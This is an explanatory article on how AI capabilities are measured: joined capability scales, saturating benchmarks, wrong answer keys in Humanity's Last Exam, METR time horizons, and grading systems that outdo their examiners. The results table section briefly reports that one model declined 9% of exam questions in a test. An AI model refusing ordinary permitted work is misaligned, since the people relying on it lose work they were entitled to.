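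Every score is noisy and the slopes are unknown, so one link like X would not be enough. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer benchmark scores, then computed the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores at once. The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the scale also needs an arbitrary anchor. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this scale in November 2026.

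The slopes help explain why some benchmarks last longer than others. A steep benchmark ranks models more clearly, but over a narrower range of ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 on WeirdML. The record rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. At that pace, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about eight months on ARC-AGI and almost two years on WeirdML.

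### What the joined scale assumes

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend the assumption as a useful simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A single number averages over such differences, so two models with the same ECI may be good at different things.

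There is fairly good evidence that the simplification works. Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with the length of task each model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. A general factor seems to underlie most test scores. However, both measures come from tests with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how models do on work that is hard to mark.

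Comparisons with people strain the assumption much more. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a proposed extension, addresses benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI, and so have no single difficulty that applies to both. The neon-sign question in Kelly and colleagues' exam is an example. The extension gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, which describes such cases better but requires more data.

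Another dispute is whether equal gains on the scale are equally impressive. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that in theory they should be, so a rise from 100 to 110 would match one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do with IQ. The objection is right, because someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curves to match and predict exactly the same scores. This would change the distances between models but not their order.

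This matters when people use the index to judge whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If a point at the top of the scale represents a smaller gain in ability than a point lower down, part of that acceleration could come from the scale itself. Their method for detecting accelerations also falsely detected one in 38% of simulations with steady progress, and they recommend combining it with other evidence.

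### Above the hardest test

Joining tests into one scale can fill the gaps between them only where at least one test still separates the models. The joined scale's information is the sum of the information from each test, so it provides very little about a system that finds every test far too easy. If the benchmarks nearest to a model at 175 on the scale had difficulties of 150 and 200, both with ARC-AGI's slope, the model would score about 99.5% on the easier one and 0.5% on the harder one. Each would provide about one forty-eighth of the information of a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 175.

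The uncertainty grows well before a model reaches 100%. In an example from *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The example assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, though, as the post notes, they are actually less noisy near the extremes. If the noise shrinks in the way Epoch AI's current method assumes, the second margin would be about 1.7 instead of 4, which is still much less precise than in the middle.

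At exactly 100%, the formula breaks down, as item response theory does with a perfect score, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that score alone would place a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would place it about 44 points above. The full calculation also uses the model's other scores, which reduces the effect. Even so, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies the choice as a weakness of the new version. A faulty answer key would distort the estimate in the other direction.

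The same problem affects tests that are too hard. If every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, researchers can tell that it is difficult but not how difficult. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. A system may therefore start to succeed on them after a smaller improvement than the scale suggests.

Epoch AI limits how far the index can go beyond its evidence by currently including a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. A system with adjusted scores above 90% on all but three of the benchmarks would get no ECI, however impressive those results. To include it again, evaluators would have to test it on more benchmarks where it still gets a reasonable number of items wrong.

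## How do evaluators make tests harder, and how long does it work?

Evaluators can ask experts to write harder questions, set problems that nobody has solved, make the tasks longer, have professionals judge finished work, or keep replacing the test items. The longest-running tests have stayed useful for a year or two, and newer ones tend to cost more to build.

### Expert questions that current models get wrong

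Humanity's Last Exam used leading AI models to filter questions written by experts. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions competed for a $500,000 prize pool, an average of $200 per question in the final exam. Contributors first had to try each question on several of the models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

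Phan and colleagues settled on the final 2,500 questions in April 2025, after paying members of the public to report errors. They also compared models with and without web search. If a model could answer a question only with search, they checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

Filtering out questions that today's models can answer makes an exam hard for those models in particular. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and a model answers 600 correctly. The organisers discard those and build an exam from the other 400, on which the model scores 0%. A second model also answers 600 of the 1,000 correctly, but only 500 of them are the same. The other 100 are in the exam, so the second model scores 25%, although the two models did equally well on the full set.

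Suppose the first model's successor answers 700 of the original questions, 550 from the discarded set and 150 from the exam. The score rises by only 10 points on the full set, but from 0% to 37.5% on the exam. This method produces a very low starting score from almost any pool of questions, so a low start is weak evidence that an exam will stay difficult. The filter also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail.

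Some of the early rise on Humanity's Last Exam probably came from this effect. But the best systems now correctly answer about three-quarters of the questions, which were chosen because earlier models failed on them, and that requires a large real improvement. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in November 2026, 22 months after o1 scored 8.0% without tools. A fairer comparison with o1 is Claude Mythos 5, which scored 59.0% without tools by June 2026, 17 months after o1's result.

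The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Refining an exam makes its scores easier to trust but doesn't necessarily make the questions harder. If the organisers remove questions with wrong answer keys, a strong model's score will go up. HLE-Diamond can probably still separate the leading models, but they score much closer to its maximum than the leading models of January 2025 did on the original exam.

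### Research-level problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath goes beyond exam questions to problems like those in mathematical research. Most of the problems are unpublished, and each has a definite answer that a program can check, such as a very large number. Models may write and run Python code while they work. The hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the day of the announcement, 6.25%, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. That is three of the 48 private problems.

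Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, in each of two runs that autumn. The runs solved eight different problems in total, so a single run's score understated what the model could solve with a second attempt.

Tier 4 lasted about 14 months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that had defeated every model, as henry (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a single model solving the whole private set a week later, when GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in one run by Epoch AI. The set was slightly smaller by then because a June revision had removed seven problems and corrected 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

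OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. This access doesn't fully explain GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score, because the model also solved every held-back problem that remained after seven problems were removed from the test, and there were at least 13 of those. A better criticism is that a checkable final answer doesn't require a proof. A model can sometimes spot a pattern in small cases and use it to compute the answer without establishing why the pattern holds.

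### Problems with no known solution

The difficulty of an unsolved problem doesn't depend on what an examiner can solve. Epoch AI runs a separate collection of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) counted 50 entries in it. A newer set makes it easier to compare models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 conjectures connected with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a computer can check the result without an answer key.

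Every system attempts the same problems with the same harness, a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. Testing on a fixed set of problems gives a success rate, which company announcements leave out.

AI systems settled famous conjectures in 2026, which may seem at odds with a score of 3%, but companies seldom disclose how many attempts those successes took or what they cost. Bloom also deliberately chose hard problems, so GPT-6 Astra might do better on a random sample of Erdős's open problems.

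The zeros are harder to interpret. A system that could solve 4% of problems like these would still fail on all 68 about one time in sixteen, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a system with no chance of solving any. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. A slightly better model may solve some of the 68, and others may remain unsolved for decades.

Solved problems also soon stop being useful as tests, because once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. One reader of the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) suggested giving each new batch of unsolved problems to several generations of models at the same time, so that all of them would attempt it before any solution existed. This works for comparing today's models with last year's, but next year's models will need another batch.

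### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled humans to complete. Its main result for a model is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured this way, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. It has the same shape as the item response curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty,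 and can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only one hour.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. The long tasks that METR wants are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault.

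A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### How the long tasks ran out

The longest time horizon of any model was about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026, even METR's enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 then succeeded on more than 80% of the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best-fitting curve crossed 50% success where there were few tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans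 instead of measuring it. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Harder tasks helped. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but this estimate is rough because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 and decided by March that this was much too low, but it was close to the November figure.

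If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would catch up in about seven months with a test whose longest tasks METR had made four times as long. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the November pace, the best public models would reach a 32-hour horizon within a month of the 27-hour result. To keep up, METR would have to make its tasks about ten times longer each year, and the cost of timing the same number of people would grow at the same rate.

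The title of Kinniment and colleagues' report says that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and cost is only part of the reason. They found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The time people take is a poor measure of a task that they find harder than the model does, and if they all fail, there is no time to record.

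Work without a checkable answer presents another difficulty, because evaluators need skilled people to mark it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tasks.

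#### How firm are the hours?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But METR's averages leave out people who failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group were as unusually fast or slow as one tester typically is compared with another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and the true November figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

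Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch could partly explain an early burst of doublings. It explains less about recent progress, which has taken place well above 30 minutes, where Fithian found the relation close to linear.

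The sharpest disagreement is about how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

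Naam estimated the METR side of this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. A large gap would still be unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. METR also bases its two-hour tasks on what a new hire could do in that time, and an experienced employee who knew the project would be faster. Although the horizon is good evidence of progress on technical tasks of this kind, it is a poor way to predict how much of a working week an employer could hand over to AI.

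### Paid work and professional acceptance

Evaluators can use work that clients have already paid for instead of inventing tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare what it delivers with the professional's original work. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

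Such projects are difficult in ways that exams are not. An agent has to handle unusual file formats, produce something that looks right, and finish every part of the job, since clients won't pay for incomplete work. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 20-point gap between leading models means the index still separates them well.

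Even a professional as good as the original freelancer could score well below 100% in this comparison. Suppose a second freelancer, just as good as the first, repeated every project. If the judges declared a tie on 10% of the projects and otherwise preferred each freelancer equally often, the second would score 55%. More ties would raise the score, but it would reach 100% only if the judges never preferred the first freelancer's work. A score of 41.3% could therefore be closer to professional quality than it sounds, and reporting a second professional's score alongside it would make the results much easier to interpret. Judging is also slow, because a person has to open and inspect every delivery.

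FrontierCode, made by Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, applies a similar standard to software. It gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and tests whether the project's maintainer would accept the fix. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Code that works can still fail if it is badly tested, changes things nobody asked to change or ignores the project's style. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by the maintainer.

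The checklist is meant to address the weakness that undermined SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests could reject a correct fix for using the wrong name. A checklist can allow for different solutions, though it may also reflect one maintainer's tastes. This approach also takes a lot of labor. The main part of version 1.1 has 100 tasks, so at 40 hours each the maintainers would have spent about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person.

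That effort kept scores low for only a few months. At the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported scores of 29.3% for that model, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on the new version, the best result in its comparison. A test is most informative when a model scores near 50%, but it then has limited time left.

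### Tests that renew themselves

ARC Prize replaces its whole test every year or so, while other evaluators try to design tests whose questions can be regularly replaced. The simplest way is to keep collecting new ones. LiveCodeBench, for instance, takes problems from recent programming contests, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training ended. But the new problems are only as hard as the contests they come from. If organisers keep writing for students of the same ability, a model that outperforms those students will do well on every new batch.

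A generator can also produce larger problems as models improve. Zhang's *The Endless Exam*, from September 2026, does this with mathematical constructions. A small problem of this type is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to 9 as possible with no three evenly spaced. The largest valid sets have five numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 9. If the range extends to 9,000, the rules stay the same, but nobody knows the size of the largest valid set. A program can still check any proposed set and count its members.

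Zhang uses 14 families of such problems and 69 specific cases. An answer's score is its size divided by that of a reference, which is either the best published construction or one that Zhang's own algorithms produced. For problems where smaller is better, he inverts the fraction. In one case, the task was to connect as many points as possible so that each has at most four neighbours and any two are at most five steps apart. GPT-6 Astra found a valid network of 203 points. The published record is 364, so it scored 0.56. A network of 400 points would score 1.10 and set a record.

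Partial credit lets the exam distinguish between models even when none of them breaks a record. Without tools, no model beat any of the 30 published records, but average scores on those cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.76. Overall, on a scale where 100 means matching the references on average, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.9 and the smallest model scored 7.6. The set-up also affected scores. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 71.9 to 43.7 when it was told to think harder, because it reached its text limit before finishing an answer on 32 of the 69 cases.

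Once systems can match the best known results, an uncapped score separates them only if they start to improve on those results. With code and web access, the three models tested averaged 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00 on the cases with published records. They clustered near 1 even though the scale has no maximum, very likely because they could look up the records and found nothing better.

The overall scores with tools, 180 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 143 for GPT-6 Astra, depend heavily on the other 39 cases, where the references may be weak. In one of these cases, GPT-6 Astra's answer was nine times the size of the reference and added 13 points to its total, whereas matching a reference adds about 1.4. Because a few easy references can raise the total this way, the published records, considered separately, are a better guide to new mathematics.

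Adaptive tests match their questions to each test-taker. Computerised exams for people have long given a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so most questions are near the person's level. Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used item response theory to do the same for language models on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, they got more valid and less noisy results with a fiftieth of the usual number of questions.

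An adaptive test saves a great deal of money, but it is limited to the questions in its bank. If even the hardest items are far too easy for a model, the test will select those items and the evaluator will learn little from the results. Combining an adaptive test with a generator like Zhang's could in principle remove that limit. The evaluator would then need to know how hard a new item is before any model has tried it, and size is an unreliable guide because some large problems have a regular structure that makes them easy.

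### How long have the methods lasted?

The table gives the first and latest scores for each method. Three of the tests have only one set of results so far.

| Method | Example | Starting score | Latest score | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 |
| Refined expert questions | HLE-Diamond | 68% (October 2026) | – | – |
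| Research-level problems | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.25% (July 2025) | 100% (September 2026) | 14 |
| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath Erdős | 3% (2026) | – | – |
| Longer tasks | METR time horizon | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours (November 2026) | 20 |
| Paid work | Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 |
| Professional acceptance | FrontierCode | 29.3%, version 1 (June 2026) | 49.1%, version 2.0 (November 2026) | 5 |
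| Generated problems | The Endless Exam | 91.9 without tools, 180 with tools (September 2026) | – | – |

Differences in tools and settings limit comparisons between these rows, and even between the two scores within a row. For FrontierCode and METR, the first and last scores come from different sets of tasks, and FrontierMath Tier 4 changed between its two scores. Refusals also complicate comparisons. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in Artificial Analysis's test, the model declined 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but still set a record of 53%.

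A model's score can depend on who runs the test. When OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for models such as o3 differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing time, or a set of 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290.

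## Who can write and mark tests for a system that outdoes the examiners?

A test with an answer key depends on the examiner having solved the questions correctly. Suppose an examiner sets the snail riddle with the ledge, solves it with the usual method and writes 8 in the key. A model that works out the snail's position day by day answers 6 and loses the mark, while a model that repeats the answer to the old riddle gets it. These errors matter little when test-takers make far more mistakes than the examiner. Once a system makes fewer mistakes than the examiner, many of its "wrong" answers may be correct.

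### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) asked theoretical physicists for the hardest problems they could devise that had a definite, unpublished answer. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer helped. One problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which means adapting the equations and solving them numerically. This took a co-author of the original paper about a day.

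GPT-6 Astra, with web access and OpenAI's coding harness Codex, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five systems got 21.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and Astra was right in every case. Its one remaining failure was a problem that no system solved, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers say the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt", so this failure may be due as much to the wording as to the physics.

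Re-marking only the answers that differ from the key could favour the model, because nobody rechecks the ones that match. The risk is small here. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a wrong answer would match a wrong key only if the physicist and the model had made the same mistake. However, some of the physicists used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes a shared mistake a little more likely.

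### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve. Humanity's Last Exam discarded such problems, and an exam that does this ends up with a larger share of wrong answer keys than the experts' original submissions had.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 items, of which 50 have wrong keys. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound items, and the organisers remove those, which leaves 190. All 50 faulty items stay in, so 50 of the remaining 240 items, or 21%, are faulty. If the models solve 95% of the sound items, only about 48 of those are left, and about half of the exam is faulty. In general, if a share *e* of the submitted items is faulty and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

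e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The experts were equally careful in both cases, and only the models improved. The example assumes that models never match a wrong key. If they matched 10% of the wrong keys, the organisers would also remove five faulty items, and the share in the first case would fall from 21% to 19%.

On an unfiltered test, a strong model that solves 99% of the 950 sound items makes about 10 real mistakes but appears to make about 60.

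### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong?

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

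The organisers replied in the version of their paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They had hired students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and they discussed each objection with the question's author until everyone agreed. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five points either way.

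The organisers found 18% disagreement on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. This rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the dispute is about how many experts have to object. The organisers have a good argument for using several, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. They also point out that some questions draw on the question writer's own experiments, which outsiders can rarely verify. This defence is weaker, because if only the writer can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong.

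In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working for the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so the number of revisions overstates the problem.

The scores give a better estimate of how much of the exam was revised. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the exam, and most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share. Before the revisions, models scored between 8% and 20% on these questions. Models evidently do sometimes give the answer that the key lists for a faulty question, though some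 revisions may have clarified the question without changing the answer.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale, 2026) looked at the 202 text-only physics questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of them, and physicists from the relevant subfields examined each of those 98. They found a faulty question or answer key in 86 cases, a correct answer that the grader had rejected in four, and a real mistake by the model in only eight.

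Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions. All 86 had counted as failures, so removing them would have raised the score to about 82% even if they had been sound. The rise therefore doesn't strengthen the physicists' case for rejecting them. The audit also left out the questions Sol had passed, some of which may be faulty too.

The same study provides better evidence from a second benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials. Experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The experts typically added a missing assumption. A question in a third benchmark, CritPt, omitted which of two common spin conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

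Across six physics benchmarks, only 19 of the 308 apparent failures that the physicists examined were clearly the model's fault. Some of those were elementary mistakes. On one question, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves.

The most defensible estimate seems to be that 15% to 25% of all questions in Humanity's Last Exam are faulty. The organisers' figure may be too low because they counted a question as faulty only if the objection survived discussion with its author, while the 26% implied by Alibaba's revisions probably includes some questions that were answerable as first written. If models never match a wrong answer key, a perfect system would score about 85% if 15% of the questions are faulty, and about 75% if 25% are. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%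 with tools, so it could be close to the highest achievable score or still have about ten points to gain.

The organisers have continued to correct the exam. In September 2026 Phan and colleagues released a new version of HLE-Rolling, which they had spent a year cleaning up with help from outside experts. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so comparing a model's scores on the two editions doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as evenly split between reasoning and knowledge questions.

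### Marking without knowing the answer

A proof checker such as Lean can mark a proof that no examiner could have written. The examiner only has to state the problem correctly, but that can be difficult. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless translation of a conjecture may have a trivial solution in a case the mathematician never meant to include. Lean also can't be used to judge whether a theorem is interesting or whether a physical theory describes the world. But translating a result into Lean can reveal mistakes that people missed. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* mentions that Joseph Tooby-Smith translated a published result about a theory with extra Higgs particles into Lean and found an error in the original literature.

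For other tasks, evaluators can check a result by running or measuring it, even if they couldn't produce it themselves, as in *The Endless Exam*. This also works for code and games, as long as the checking program measures the right thing, which some of SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests did not. In theoretical physics, as *PHYRD* (2026) points out, running code and matching numbers don't establish that an argument is valid. Chandra and colleagues accepted this limitation when they gave the models values for the physical constants, so that every formula became a number a program could compare with the answer key. A model could therefore get full marks for the right number even if its argument was bad.

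Without that conversion, simple grading programs can reject correct answers. On a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the program gave Sol no credit. Ansari and colleagues traced 88 of the 130 apparent failures on PHYBench and a similar benchmark, PRISM-Physics, to grader errors of this general kind. On UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the grading, they found only three such errors among 22 failures.

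#### AI judges

A language model is often better than a fixed rule at judging whether two expressions mean the same thing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judging model is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This keeps the marking consistent, but the model must follow the key even where the key is wrong.

An AI judge can also mark work without an answer key, and it may then recognise a correct answer that the examiner missed. But it may share the tested system's mistakes, because both have learned from much the same text. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two people who worked separately. A judge less capable than the system also struggles, as a human examiner does, to mark work beyond its own ability.

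AI is probably most useful for finding answer keys that people should check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam, and students had presumably lost marks on them too. A model's confidence can also help identify wrong keys. Zhai and colleagues measured the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's gap fell from 63 to 28 points after the corrections, so it had often been confident in answers that the old key marked wrong. People should still make the final decision, because adopting whatever answer most models give would hide any mistake they all make.

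#### Expert panels and comparisons

Experts can mark explanations, designs and other work that has no single right answer. They can also mark some work they could not have done themselves, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. The physicists in TheoPhysEval accepted that Astra was right on problems where their own first attempts had failed.

Adding experts helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If three experts judge an answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the question is so hard that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than one expert. Experts are also scarce. Ansari and colleagues could find enough to review only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems. Alibaba's 689 unresolved questions suggest that even a large review will leave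 many disputes open.

Evaluators can ask which of two answers is better instead of deciding whether either is right. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, turns such comparisons into Elo ratings and accounts for 15% of Artificial Analysis's index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Comparisons need no answer key and have no maximum score, and they suit reports or designs whose quality is a matter of degree. But they can't show whether the preferred report is correct, and a judge who can't follow either argument may choose the better-written one.

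These methods don't work when a system produces a long argument that the best experts can't follow, in a field without formal proofs. Nobody can reliably mark such an argument until someone tests its conclusions.

### Who counts as the human in "better than humans"?

Chandra and colleagues conclude that frontier systems now match world experts at calculation, but they did not give the 50 problems to a separate group of physicists. The claim that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day is an estimate. The closest thing to a human score is the accuracy of the contributors' own solutions. If five of those had contained errors, the contributors would have scored 90% on their own questions. This supports the comparison with Astra, though the contributors might have checked their work more carefully if they had been sitting an exam.

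A human baseline can vary greatly with who takes the test. A question's author can usually answer it, while a specialist in a neighbouring field may not understand the wording. No single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems in TheoPhysEval, so a model can outscore every individual who takes the test and still be worse than the right specialist on each problem. To report a human baseline fairly, researchers would need to say whether it describes a typical person, a typical expert or the best person for each question.

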